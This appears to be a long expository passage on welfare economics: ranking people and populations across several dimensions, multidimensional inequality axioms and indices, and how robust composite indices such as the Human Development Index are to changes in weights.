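Overriding preferences is easier to defend when the planner doesn't know them or has good reason not to use them. Fleurbaey and Trannoy's example of the first case is postgraduate education, since many countries have no market that would reveal how much people value it. Their example of the second is black markets in kidneys, which provide some information about what poor people would accept for a kidney, though few would want a welfare analysis to use it. Sen's point that deprived people learn to want little is another reason to be cautious about some preferences, but it doesn't justify ignoring the priorities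 of people who have had plenty of opportunity to form them.

A planner who wants to respect preferences can apply dominance only between people with the same priorities. Tungodden and Vallentyne extend this to people whose priorities have the same structure but attach to different goods. Persons 1 and 2 meet this condition because person 1 values health exactly as person 2 values education. Person 1 with (5, 5) is then as well off as person 2 with (5, 5), and therefore better off than person 2 with (4, 4). Since each person is indifferent between the two original situations, person 1 is also better off than person 2 in the second, where she has less of both goods.

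This treats the two sets of priorities alike, but it does not compare people whose priorities lack this matching structure. If leisure has a natural limit and income does not, for example, the two cannot exchange roles. Tungodden and Vallentyne acknowledge that relatively few people may have matching priorities and call the ranking radically incomplete. A planner who uses it often cannot say who is worse off, and therefore whom to help first.

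Fleurbaey prefers a third option, known to economists as the fairness approach. In one version, the planner chooses a reference combination and finds the multiple of it that each person considers as good as what she has. With a reference of (1, 1), the multiple is 5 for person 1 and 4 for person 2 in both of the original situations, so person 1 is better off in both. The calculation uses each person's own priorities and doesn't require measuring happiness. It also preserves dominance within a narrow range of combinations, the multiples of the reference. Fleurbaey proves that any index that is continuous, respects preferences and preserves dominance within such a range must belong to the fairness approach, provided that for any combination a person might have, the range includes one she considers equally good.

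The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference. With (2, 1) as the reference, the multiples are about 2.9 for person 1 and 3.2 for person 2, so person 2 is better off in both situations, even the first, where she has (4, 4) and person 1 has (5, 5). Tungodden and Vallentyne object that no single reference can be neutral between all the kinds of priorities people may have.

An equal share of the available resources would be a less arbitrary reference. In the second situation that share is (6.5, 2.5). Person 1 prefers it to her own (6, 2), while person 2 prefers her own (7, 3), which is some reason to think person 2 is treated better. In the first situation the equal share is (4.5, 4.5), and the same comparison suggests that person 1 is treated better. Both verdicts agree with dominance, but the planner has changed her mind about who is better off even though each person considers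 her own two situations equally good. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove a related limit: no ranking of distributions can satisfy weak Pareto and, for all possible resources, put the efficient distributions in which nobody dominates anybody else at the top. They do construct a ranking that works as long as the resources stay in fixed proportions.

A planner unwilling to pick a reference could borrow Sen's idea and rank two people only when every reference gives the same order. This ranking would be transitive and would respect each person's priorities, but it would rank far fewer pairs. Person 1 with (5, 5) would rank above person 2 only if person 2 considered her own situation no better than having a third of person 1's health and education, so (5, 5) and (4, 4) would be unranked.

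## How can populations be ranked when several dimensions are unequal?

A ministry that compares whole populations has to consider how health and education are distributed across people as well as the total amount of each. Economists put this information in a table with one row per person and one column per dimension. Most then judge every row by the same standard, which sets aside the conflict with people's own priorities. List (1999), in *Multidimensional Inequality Measurement*, divides the problem into two stages. An economist first states criteria for when one table is clearly more equal than another, which usually gives an incomplete ordering. If she needs to rank every pair, she then chooses an index that agrees with those criteria and assigns each table a single number.

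Four populations of two people each are enough to show most of the difficulties. Health and education each total 5 in every population, so the populations differ only in how much health and education each person has.

| Population | Person 1 (health, education) | Person 2 (health, education) |
|---|---|---|
| X | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Y | (4, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Z | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| V | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

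In Z the two people are in the same situation. In Y person 1 has more of everything, and V is a milder version of Y. In X each person is ahead in one dimension.

### Averaging people's situations

With a single dimension such as income, economists usually start from the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, under which moving income from a poorer person to a richer one increases inequality if nothing else changes. The usual test is to line people up from poorest to richest and add up their incomes along the line, which traces out a Lorenz curve. Incomes of 2, 4 and 6 give running totals of 2, 6 and 12, while incomes of 1, 4 and 7 give 1, 5 and 12. The first set's running total is never lower, so it is more equal. But incomes of 2, 3 and 7 give 2, 5 and 12, and incomes of 1, 5 and 6 give 1, 6 and 12. Each set has the higher total at one point, so the test cannot rank them, and the ordering is incomplete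 even in one dimension.

Economists trust this ordering partly because several lines of reasoning lead to it. Faure and Gravel (2021) describe a theorem by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya that four definitions of an indisputable equalisation are equivalent. One definition uses Pigou-Dalton transfers. Another requires agreement among all inequality-averse observers who convert income into well-being by the same increasing and concave function, meaning that each extra unit of income adds less well-being than the one before. The other two are tests that a researcher can apply to data. In several dimensions, however, no simple criterion has won general support, even among theorists, as Muller and Trannoy (2012) observe in *Multidimensional inequality comparisons*.

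The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed the best-known extension, uniform majorization, in 1977. It compares a population with one in which each person's situation has been replaced by a weighted average of everybody's, with the same weights for every dimension. The weights form a bistochastic matrix, a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. The row sums make each new situation an average, and the column sums keep total health and total education the same. The new population is more equal than the old one, unless people have only changed places.

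With two people, averaging means that each keeps a share 1 − t of her own situation and takes a share t of the other's. Setting t to a half turns X, Y or V into Z, and setting it to a third turns Y into V. So Z is the most equal of the four, and V is more equal than Y. But uniform majorization doesn't rank X against Y or V. Averaging X can't produce Y or V, because each person's health and education still add up to 5, whereas they add up to 8 and 2 in Y and to 6 and 4 in V. Averaging Y or V can't produce X, because it always gives each person as much health as education, which nobody in X has.

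For two people this is simply a Pigou-Dalton transfer made in every dimension at once and in the same proportion. With more people, uniform majorization ranks some pairs that no series of two-person transfers could. Suppose three people start at (6, 0), (0, 6) and (0, 0) and end at (3, 3), (0, 3) and (3, 0). Each ends halfway between two of the starting points, so the result is more equal. But two-person averaging could not produce it. The starting points form a triangle, and the first average pulls two people in from its corners, after which at least one of the end points is out of reach. (List gives the two criteria as equivalent whenever there are at most two dimensions, but this example has only two.)

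Averaging also requires a scale with a meaningful halfway point. Three years of schooling is halfway between two and four, but there may be no halfway point between "fair" and "good" health. *Bidimensional Inequalities with an Ordinal Variable* addresses this case by comparing populations in which one attribute has a scale with meaningful distances and the other can only be ranked.

### Having the most of everything

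Many people would call Y more unequal than X, since the same person in Y comes first in both dimensions. Measuring inequality separately in each dimension would show no difference, because the health scores in both populations are 4 and 1, and so are the education scores. *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status* (Atkinson and Bourguignon, 1982) developed criteria that take account of such correlation between dimensions. The political theorist Michael Walzer reached a similar view the following year. As List describes Walzer's idea of "complex equality", a society can better tolerate inequality within each sphere of life if different people are ahead in different spheres.

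Tsui (1999) turned this idea into an axiom called correlation-increasing majorization in *Multidimensional inequality and multidimensional generalized entropy measures*. If one of any two people is given the lower of their two scores in every dimension and the other is given the higher, the population becomes more unequal, unless the two have merely swapped situations. Reassigning the scores in X this way gives one person (1, 1) and the other (4, 4), which is Y, so X is more equal than Y.

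The correlation axiom and uniform majorization never directly rank the same pair of distributions. The rearrangements covered by the correlation axiom leave the set of scores in each dimension unchanged, while the averaging covered by uniform majorization changes it in at least one dimension, unless people have only changed places. Using both axioms therefore ranks more pairs than using either alone, and transitivity adds others. In List's example, three people have scores for education, health and income. If we narrow the gaps within each dimension and also rearrange the scores so that the same person no longer leads in all three, the two axioms together rank the result as more equal than the original, although neither axiom alone ranks this pair.

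In the two-person case, Z now ranks above both X and V, and X and V both rank above Y. Only X and V are unranked against each other. V has smaller gaps in each dimension, but in X the gaps offset each other.

Kolm also proposed a criterion based on prices. We assign each dimension a price, add up the value of each person's situation, and use the Lorenz test to compare the totals. One population is more equal than another only if it passes the test at every set of prices. This has the same structure as Sen's intersection approach, with prices in place of admissible weights. Kolm allowed negative prices. List proved that if we allow only prices of zero or more, the criterion includes both uniform majorization and the correlation axiom.

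The example shows why the sign of the weights matters. If health has weight w and education 1 − w, the two people in X have totals of 1 + 3w and 4 − 3w, which both lie between 1 and 4 for any w from 0 to 1. In Y the totals are always 4 and 1, so X is more equal than Y at every weight except 0 and 1, where they tie. But a weight of 1 on health and −1 on education reverses the order, because it gives totals of 3 and −3 in X and zero for both people in Y. A ministry that adds up dimensions with positive weights and wants equal totals will therefore find it hard to reject the correlation axiom.

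### Substitutes or complements?

Suppose, however, that a ministry wants the greatest total well-being and measures each person's well-being by the square root of h + e, where h is health and e is education. The total is about 4.47 for X and 4.24 for Y, so X is better. If the ministry uses the square root of h × e instead, the total is 4 for X and 5 for Y, so Y, where health and education are more correlated, is better.

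Under the first formula, health and education are substitutes, meaning that an extra unit of education is worth less to a healthier person. Under the second, they are complements, and the extra unit is worth more. A formula's cross-derivative, which measures how more health changes the value of extra education, is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. If it is zero, as with √h + √e, the correlation between health and education does not affect the score, and both X and Y score 6.

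Health and education might be complements, since a healthy person may have more years in which to use an education and more energy to acquire one. But a ministry that maximised total welfare on this basis would direct schooling towards the healthy, and so give less to people who are already worse off in health. Sen made a similar objection to utilitarianism in *Equality of What?*, pointing out that it may give a person with a disability less income because she gains less from each unit.

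Muller and Trannoy defend a negative cross-derivative as a principle of compensation. In their example, income can compensate for poor health, so a healthier person has a weaker claim on redistributed income. They add that this difference should matter less as income rises, because a rich person who is ill may deserve less compensation than a poor one. These are judgements about what society should do, and someone can accept them while believing that healthy people benefit more from income. The judgements are more persuasive for income and health than for health and education, since a ministry can transfer income but can't always make up for bad health with more schooling.

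The dispute also conflates how unequal a population is with how good it is overall. If well-being is the square root of h times e, both people in X have a well-being of 2, while in Y one person has 4 and the other has 1. Y has the higher total well-being, but also the more unequal distribution of it. Someone can therefore consider Y better overall and still agree that it is more unequal.

Even when the dimensions are complements, a ministry may prefer X if it cares enough about the worse-off person. Suppose it values well-being of u at −1/u, so that losses at the bottom count heavily. X then scores −1 and Y scores −1.25. If it values u at its logarithm instead, X and Y score the same. Whether the correlation axiom holds therefore depends on how strongly the dimensions complement each other, which favors Y, and on how averse the ministry is to unequal well-being, which favors X.

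### Agreement among valuation functions

Atkinson and Bourguignon rank populations without choosing a single welfare formula. They assume that social welfare is the sum of a function U(h, e) over everyone in the population, and they rank one population above another only if every U in a given class gives that ranking. Sen requires the same unanimity, but across weights rather than whole functions. Atkinson and Bourguignon define the class by the signs of certain derivatives of U, and they check for unanimity with stochastic dominance tests adapted from portfolio theory.

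The simplest class requires that more of either dimension is never worse and that the two are substitutes. The test for this class compares the share of people in each population who are at or below both a health threshold and an education threshold. If one population's share is no higher than the other's at every pair of thresholds, every U in the class scores that population at least as high. With both thresholds at 1, the share is zero in X and a half in Y, and X's share is no higher than Y's at any other pair of thresholds.

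If the dimensions are complements, the relevant share is of people at or below at least one threshold. With both thresholds at 1, this is everyone in X but only half of the people in Y, and Y now does at least as well as X at every pair of thresholds. The argument about cross-derivatives is therefore between those who favour X because they worry about people who are badly off in both dimensions, and those who favour Y because they worry about how many people are badly off in at least one. If the ministry admits functions of both kinds, it cannot rank X and Y.

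Adding conditions on U, like narrowing a range of weights, can rank more pairs and never ranks fewer. Palmisano and Petrillo (2021), in *A general rank-dependent approach for distributional comparisons*, point out that this requires stricter assumptions and makes the results harder to interpret. Atkinson and Bourguignon's conditions, for example, restrict the signs of derivatives up to the fourth, which few people have views about.

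Conditions of this kind do not always reproduce uniform majorization either. Suppose U must also have non-increasing returns in each dimension separately. The function 10(h + e) − he qualifies for scores up to 10, and it gives X 92, Z 87.5 and Y 83. It ranks X above Z because strength in one dimension reduces the need for the other enough to make two specialists better off in total than two people in the middle. But √h + √e also qualifies, and it ranks Z above X, by about 6.32 to 6. These conditions therefore leave X and Z unranked. To guarantee that averaging never lowers the total, U must be jointly concave in the two dimensions, meaning that a mixture of two situations is worth at least the same mixture of their values.

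All functions in this class rank Z at least as high as Y. Moving from Y to Z takes from a person who has more of both and gives to a person who has less of both, so it is much more like a transfer from rich to poor than the move from X to Z is. Mathematicians call such functions inframodular, meaning that a given addition is worth no more to someone who already has more of everything. In *Multidimensional Pigou–Dalton transfers and social evaluation functions*, Basili, Casaca, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2017) build on a simple class of these functions to derive a way of evaluating populations that accommodates both a Pigou-Dalton principle and the correlation axiom. *Measuring multidimensional inequality of opportunity* uses the general form of the substitutes assumption to characterise the inequality-averse class of social welfare functions.

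In 1987 Atkinson and Bourguignon proposed a different test for cases where one dimension can compensate for the other. They divided households into groups by need, such as family size, and assumed that extra income is worth more to a needier household. The test starts with the neediest group and adds the next neediest in turn, checking at each step whether one population still does at least as well as the other. Anyone using the test must rank the groups by need, but doesn't have to decide how much more income a family of five needs than a family of three.

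Muller and Trannoy extend this approach to populations in which needs are distributed differently. For income and health, they give two conditions that together are enough to rank one population above another. First, for every income line and health threshold, the total income shortfall of people below both must be no larger in the higher-ranked population. Second, its health distribution must pass a Lorenz test on its own. These conditions are not necessary, so a population that fails them may still be better by every function in their class. Palmisano and Petrillo, by contrast, weight each person's income by that person's rank within a needs group, and allow a planner to give special attention to inequality at the top as well as at the bottom.

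### From axioms to complete indices

None of the criteria that combine averaging with the correlation axiom has yet ranked X against V, but an index always will. Tsui looked for indices that agree with uniform majorization and the correlation axiom and also meet some standard requirements, such as not depending on which person has which row. He found that they must belong to one family, the multidimensional generalized entropy measures. To calculate one of them, we divide each person's health and education by the population averages, multiply the two ratios together and take the reciprocal. The index is the average of these reciprocals minus 1. It is zero for Z, about 0.13 for V, 0.56 for X and 2.32 for Y.

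Tsui's derivation relies on decomposability, which requires that overall inequality depend only on inequality within subgroups and on the differences between their averages. List drops this requirement because it ignores how each person compares with every other person, which may matter as well as how they compare with another group's average. To build his first index, he scales each dimension by its average, raises every score to a power between 0 and 1, adds up each person's results, and applies a generalised version of the Gini coefficient (an index based on the Lorenz curve that is zero when everyone has the same). He models a second index on one that Anthony Atkinson proposed for income. Both satisfy uniform majorization and the correlation axiom without being decomposable in Tsui's sense.

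A simpler way to extend the Gini coefficient is to calculate it for each dimension and take the average. In 2005, Thibault Gajdos and John Weymark derived indices that start with each dimension separately. They assumed separability, which means that if two populations have the same distribution of education, person by person, their ranking depends only on health. This assumption contradicts the correlation axiom.

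To see why, list the person with education of 4 first in both X and Y. Health is then 1 and 4 in X, and 4 and 1 in Y. By separability, the ranking of the two populations stays the same if everyone's education changes to 2.5. The populations then differ only in which person has which health level, so they are equally unequal. X and Y must therefore also be equally unequal, but the correlation axiom ranks Y as more unequal. The argument does not require every pair to have a ranking, so an incomplete ordering cannot satisfy both principles either.

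Decancq and Lugo (2009), in *Measuring Inequality of Well-Being with a Correlation-Sensitive Multidimensional Gini Index*, compare two Gini indices that differ only in the order of aggregation. The first index starts by combining people's outcomes within each dimension, while the second starts by combining the dimensions for each person. They favour the second because it can respond to correlation between dimensions.

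Combining dimensions first leads to a different problem. Suppose three people have (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2), and we measure each person's well-being by the square root of the product of their two numbers. All three have well-being of 2, so there is no inequality. If we average the first two people's situations, both move to (2.5, 2.5) and have well-being of 2.5, while the third stays at 2. The population is now more equal by uniform majorization, but less equal in measured well-being. Valentino Dardanoni noticed this kind of conflict in 1995 and blamed the uniform majorization axiom. Weymark later treated it as a criticism of the indices.

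Foster and Lokshin (2024), in *Multidimensional and Specific Inequalities*, keep the axiom and ask which indices satisfy it. They consider indices that combine each person's scores into a total and then apply a standard inequality measure to the totals. They assume that the combining formula is continuous, concave and strictly increasing, and that it doubles when every score doubles. They prove that, under the axiom, this formula has to be a weighted sum. Such an index still responds to correlation between dimensions, because giving one person the higher score in every dimension makes the totals more unequal.

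Their Gini version equals a weighted average of the separate Gini coefficients minus the amount by which inequality would rise if the same people came first in every dimension. With equal weights, both separate coefficients in X are 0.3 and the amount subtracted is also 0.3, so the index is zero. In Y nothing is subtracted, so the index is 0.3. Foster and Lokshin noted that no government regularly uses an index of multidimensional inequality, and they designed this one for governments to use. They illustrate it with data from Azerbaijan.

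The drawback is that X and Z both score zero. A person with health of 4 and education of 1 counts as equal to a person with health of 1 and education of 4, and the pair counts as no less equal than two people at (2.5, 2.5). Foster and Lokshin accept this, and require averaging to strictly reduce inequality only when it changes the set of totals. A ministry that thinks Z is clearly more equal than X must give up either the strict form of the axiom or combining each person's dimensions with this kind of formula.

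The indices also give conflicting rankings of the pair that the criteria left unranked. Lower scores mean less inequality, and Z scores zero on every index.

| Index | X | V | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate Gini coefficients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gini of equally weighted totals | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Generalised Gini with power 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.209 |
| Generalised Gini with power 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
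| Generalized entropy example | 0.56 | 0.13 | 2.32 |

The third and fourth rows use the same index from List's paper with different powers, and changing the power reverses the order of X and V. Choosing a power raises the same difficulty the ministry originally had with weights, though less visibly, since it is hard to see what would justify 0.5 over 0.1. By contrast, every index except the first ranks both V and X as more equal than Y, as the axioms require.

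Some recent work extends the incomplete ordering to several dimensions. *Lorenz map, inequality ordering and curves based on multidimensional rearrangements* (2022) introduces a Lorenz ordering that can rank a population as more unequal when gaps within dimensions grow or when the dimensions become more closely associated. Foster and Lokshin's approach also lets researchers compare whole Lorenz curves once the weights are fixed.

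A ministry could also apply the intersection approach to the totals. X is at least as equal as V whenever health gets between a third and two thirds of the weight and education gets the rest. Staff can therefore rank the pair if they accept that range and agree that a weighted sum is the right way to describe how well off a person is.

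## How many comparisons do incomplete rankings settle?

Vector dominance ranked two of the ministry's six pairs of programmes. In general, the number of pairs it ranks depends on the number of dimensions and on whether options that do well in one dimension tend to do well in the others.

### The arithmetic of dominance

The share of pairs that vector dominance ranks is easiest to calculate when no two options tie and the dimensions are independent, so that an option's health score doesn't help predict its education score. With two dimensions, the option with the higher health score also has the higher education score half the time, so dominance ranks half of all pairs. Each further dimension has an even chance of ranking the pair the same way, which halves the share again. With k dimensions, dominance ranks a random pair with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1/4 for three dimensions and 1/512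 for ten.

Someone who has to choose will care more about how many options remain undominated. Suppose we score 100 options on health and education and list them by health score, best first. Only options higher on the list can dominate a given option, so the option in place i is undominated exactly when it has the best education score of the first i options. The chance of that is 1/i, so the expected number of undominated options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

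The same list works for three dimensions. The option in place i is undominated if no option above it beats it on both education and participation. Among i options, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i are undominated on those two dimensions, so the chance that any one of them is undominated is that sum divided by i. Adding these chances for all 100 places gives an average of about 14.3 undominated options.

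With ten unrelated dimensions, the chance that a given rival beats a given option on all ten is 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of 99 rivals does so is below 10 per cent, so on average at least 90 of the 100 options remain. A planner with two or three unrelated goals can discard most of a long list without weighing the goals against each other, but a planner with ten can discard very little of it.

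With two independent dimensions, dominance ranks half the pairs whether there are 100 options or 10,000. But the expected number of undominated options rises only from 5.2 to 9.8, so a planner with 10,000 options can expect to discard 99.9 per cent of them.

### Correlated and opposed dimensions

Real dimensions are seldom independent. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) measures how closely they are related with Kendall's tau (τ), which is the share of pairs on which two dimensions agree minus the share on which they disagree, and runs from −1 to 1. With two dimensions and no ties, vector dominance ranks a pair exactly when the dimensions agree, so it ranks a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs.

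A similar formula holds for three dimensions. For any two options, either all three dimensions agree or two agree against the third. In the first case, all three pairs of dimensions agree, and in the second only one does. Dominance therefore ranks a share (1 + τ₁₂ + τ₁₃ + τ₂₃)/4 of all pairs of options. In the 2004 data for the Human Development Index, the correlations between health, education and income were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.58, so dominance ranks just under 70 per cent of pairs. If the dimensions were independent, it would rank 25 per cent. With four or more dimensions, the correlations no longer determine the share, but Foster and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed (1 + τ)/2 for the least correlated pair of dimensions.

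Dominance settles fewer comparisons when improving one dimension means worsening another. If all the ministry's programmes cost the same, and each extra point of health comes at the expense of education, no programme dominates any other. People dividing a fixed budget often face this situation.

Foster and colleagues counted the pairs of countries that keep their order under every possible weighting. The last column below shows what the result would be if the dimensions were independent.

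| Index | Countries | Dimensions | Pairs ranked | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 177 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance Index, two groups | 149 | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance Index, six groups | 149 | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental Performance Index, ten variables | 149 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 157 | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

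The Human Development Index has three dimensions but ranks more pairs than the two-dimensional version of the environmental index. Foster and colleagues conclude that the number of dimensions does not by itself affect how many pairs can be ranked. For example, adding an exact copy of the education score would change no comparisons if the two copies split the original weight. A new dimension reduces the share of pairs that can be ranked only when it orders some pairs differently from the existing dimensions.

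Foster and colleagues prove that the share of comparisons settled by dominance rises if we take two unranked options and give one of them the higher score in every dimension and the other the lower. When the options are people, the correlation axiom counts this rearrangement as an increase in inequality. The share is highest when people rank in the same order in every dimension, so it would be a mistake to treat a high share as an achievement.

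### How well do published country rankings hold up?

The 70 per cent figure for the Human Development Index averages over different kinds of comparison. Dominance ranks a rich country with long lives and good schools above a poor one with neither, but among the ten highest-scoring countries it ranked only 4 of the 45 pairs.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in a companion paper also called *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, measure how far the weights can move before two countries change places. With equal weights, Ireland scored 0.006 above Canada, but Canada was 0.037 ahead on health. Dividing 0.006 by the sum of the two gaps gives a robustness of about 14 per cent. The order therefore reverses once the weights have moved 14 per cent of the way from equal weights to counting only health, when health has about 43 per cent of the weight. Australia also scored 0.006 above Sweden,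 but its robustness is 100 per cent because it led on all three dimensions, a difference that can't be seen from the published scores alone.

If every dimension must get between 25 and 50 per cent of the weight, the share of ranked pairs rises to about 92 per cent among all 177 countries, and to 20 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. These results are for the index as it was before 2010, when the United Nations replaced the weighted sum with a geometric mean. The new formula does not affect dominance, which depends only on the separate scores, but the United Nations also changed some of the indicators, so the share may be different now.

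Claims that a country has progressed are less robust than comparisons between countries. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, found that more than two-thirds of the increases in countries' Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the alternative weights they selected.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses household data instead of national averages. It records whether each household is deprived in each of ten indicators, such as nutrition, schooling and sanitation, and counts the household as poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least a third of the total. A country's score combines the share of people who are poor with the average extent of their deprivation. Many of the index's critics since its launch in 2010 have objected to its weights or its one-third cutoff.

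Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2022), in *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, tested the version introduced in 2018 on surveys of 8.8 million people in 105 countries. They found that 95 per cent of pairwise country comparisons were robust when the cutoff varied between a fifth and a half, and almost 90 per cent were robust across plausible weightings. Sub-Saharan Africa was the poorest region at every cutoff, and Europe and Central Asia was the least poor. But Latin America looked less poor than East Asia and the Pacific at cutoffs near a fifth, and no longer did at a half.

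The poverty index's 90 per cent is for a limited range of weights, so it should be compared with the Human Development Index's 92 per cent, not its 70. These figures therefore do not show that the poverty index is more robust. Its yes-or-no indicators also ignore how far a household is above or below each threshold, which removes disagreements before the comparison begins.

Alkire, Kanagaratnam, Nogales and Suppa (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, an early draft, note that survey samples are rarely large enough for full dominance tests on more than three indicators. They therefore tested a limited range of alternatives, comparing 1,226 regions within 98 countries under 231 weightings, ten cutoffs and six versions of the index that each left out one indicator of living standards. The results changed little when the weights and cutoffs stayed within plausible ranges.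 Omitting a single indicator could matter as much as a reasonable change in the weights, although researchers test for this much less often. Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky (2020), in *On the Robustness of Multidimensional Counting Poverty Orderings*, have since proposed dominance conditions for indices of this type, which test robustness to weights, cutoffs and the formula for individual poverty.

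### Dominance tests on whole populations

Dominance tests that compare how several dimensions are distributed across people are more demanding. Duclos, Sahn and Younger (2010), in *Partial Multidimensional Inequality Orderings*, applied such tests to data on the haemoglobin levels and household assets of women in India in 1999, and on the test scores and household assets of Mexican high-school students in 2008. For many pairs of populations, real and simulated, they could not establish that either was more unequal. They found robust rankings of inequality significantly harder to obtain than the poverty rankings in their earlier work.

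Part of the explanation is that a population can have less poverty because it is richer on average, whereas comparisons of relative inequality exclude differences in averages. The correlation between dimensions is just as important. Duclos and colleagues prove that if the two dimensions have a higher covariance in one population than in another, the first cannot rank as less unequal over the whole range of their test, however narrow its gaps within each dimension. Comparing one dimension at a time would miss this, and they found that doing so leads too readily to the conclusion that one population is more equal.

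A dominance test may be inconclusive because the sample is too small to detect a dominance relation that exists, so an inconclusive result does not show that two populations are unranked in Sen's sense. A larger sample can resolve that doubt, but if the populations' dominance curves cross, it will only confirm the crossing.

First-order dominance is an even more cautious test. In *Ordinal multidimensional inequality*, Sonne-Schmidt, Tarp and Østerdal (2013) rank one population above another if moving people to worse outcomes is enough to turn the first into the second. The test doesn't require deciding which dimension matters more or whether the dimensions are substitutes. The paper applies its methods to childhood poverty in Mozambique, using two yes-or-no indicators at a time.

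With two such indicators, first-order dominance requires checking four inequalities, one for each set of outcomes that includes every outcome worse than one of its members, excluding the empty set and the set of all outcomes. The number of inequalities rises to 18 for three indicators and 7,579 for five. One failed inequality is enough to leave the populations unranked.

### What it takes to rank more pairs

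Anyone who finds these rankings too incomplete can extend them, but every method adds a judgement that dominance did without.

Limiting each dimension to between a quarter and half of the weight raised the share of comparisons settled for the Human Development Index from 70 to 92 per cent. These limits add a judgement about how much each dimension deserves to count, and because they are centred on equal weights, they assume that equal weights are roughly right. They also make the ranking depend on how the United Nations converts income into a score, whereas dominance gives the same answer under any conversion that keeps countries in order of income.

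Reducing the number of dimensions can settle more comparisons, but it usually requires such judgements too. In the environmental index, combining ten variables into two groups raised the share of ranked pairs from 1.5 to 47.4 per cent, but the index's designers had to fix the weights within each group. A critic who disputes those weights will not accept the additional rankings. Dropping a variable altogether is more drastic because it gives that variable zero weight. If two variables always rank pairs the same way, however, a researcher can drop one of them without changing any ranking.

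A stronger axiom can also help settle more comparisons. The table adapts three populations from Sonne-Schmidt and colleagues. Each number is how many people out of 16 are in that situation.

| Population | Neither healthy nor educated | Healthy only | Educated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| H | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

First-order dominance ranks G above H, because moving one person in G from "both" to "healthy only" produces H. It cannot rank F against G or H, because F has fewer people with neither good but also fewer with both. If we also accept the correlation axiom, under which it is worse for the same people to miss out on both goods, F ranks above G and therefore above H, so all three pairs are ranked. Someone who thinks health and education are complements has no reason to accept the two new rankings.

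*Decomposing bivariate dominance for social welfare comparisons* (Gottschalk, Range and colleagues, 2015) provides an algorithm that shows how much a ranking depends on this axiom. The algorithm breaks the difference between two populations into losses, where people move to worse outcomes, and switches, which only increase correlation. The difference between F and G consists entirely of switches. A reader who rejects the axiom can use this decomposition to see which rankings to ignore.

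The last method uses average ranks in a partially ordered set, or poset, which is the mathematical term for a set with an incomplete ordering. We list every complete ordering that preserves the rankings we already have, then average each option's position across the list. For the ministry's four programmes, the only requirement is that A and B come above D, and eight complete orderings satisfy it. A and B have an average rank of 1.875, C has 2.5 and D has 3.75, so this method puts A and B above C without weights.

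It does so by treating all eight orderings as equally important, so adding a poor option can change which programme comes first. Suppose someone proposes a fifth programme, E, with scores of 1 for health, 2 for education and 6 for participation. C is better than E on every dimension, but E is unranked against the other three. There are now 20 compatible orderings, and C's average rank is 2, ahead of A and B at 2.25. Nothing about A, B or C has changed, and no one would choose E while C was available. An official who wanted C to win could therefore submit a weak proposal like E. Average ranks may be useful for summarising a fixed list of countries, but they are a poor basis for choosing from a list that people can add to. They are also hard to calculate for long lists, since even ten options with no rankings between them have more than 3.6 million complete orderings.

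### What is left to choose from

The share of ranked pairs can be a poor guide to how much choice remains. Suppose that one of 100 options dominates all the others, and no other pair is ranked. Dominance ranks only 2 per cent of pairs, but it settles the choice. Now suppose that the options fall into two groups of 50. Every option in the first group dominates every option in the second, and the second group is completely ordered, but no options in the first group are ranked against one another. Dominance then ranks about 75 per cent of pairs but leaves 50 options to choose from.

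Six of the top ten countries in the Human Development Index were undominated in the 2004 data: Norway, Iceland, Australia, Ireland, Japan and the United States. No country outside the top ten could dominate them, because it would need a higher overall score, so at least six of the 177 countries were undominated even though dominance ranked 70 per cent of all pairs. Restricting each weight to between 25 and 50 per cent leaves only Norway and Iceland undominated among the ten. This still ranks fewer than half of the pairs in the top ten, but it narrows the candidates for the best country to two.

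Most real choices are more like comparing the top ten countries than comparing all of them, because a ministry's shortlist usually excludes the worst proposals. If all dominated options have been removed, vector dominance cannot rank any of the remaining pairs. Results for all pairs will therefore tend to overstate how much dominance helps with the final decision.

The undominated options may also include very bad ones. An option with the highest score in any one dimension is undominated, however badly it does in the others. The richest country in the world would be undominated even if it had the shortest lives and no schools. Excluding it requires a minimum weight on health or education, but a few per cent may be enough if other countries are nearly as rich.

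## How can an agent choose when no option is best?

Suppose the ministry's staff can agree only that each dimension gets at least 20 per cent of the weight. Programmes A, B and C are all undominated, none is at least as good as both of the others, and the ministry can fund only one. (Having several dimensions does not always lead to this. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that the missing rankings are between options, not between objectives, and that a consumer with complete preferences can rank every basket of apples and oranges.) Sen thinks the ministry may choose any of the three. Some of his critics think such a choice has no justification, and others think one programme is better and the staff have yet to find out which.

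### Undominated and optimal options

Every optimal option is undominated, because if an option is at least as good as everything else, nothing can be better than it. But an undominated option need not be optimal, as A, B and C show.

Sen's favourite illustration is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. The donkey is usually taken to be indifferent between them, which Sen finds less interesting because both haystacks are then optimal and it loses nothing by taking either. In his 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he prefers a reading in which the donkey cannot rank the haystacks. Neither is then optimal, but both are undominated and far better than starving, so he concludes that the donkey should take either one rather than wait for an optimal option.

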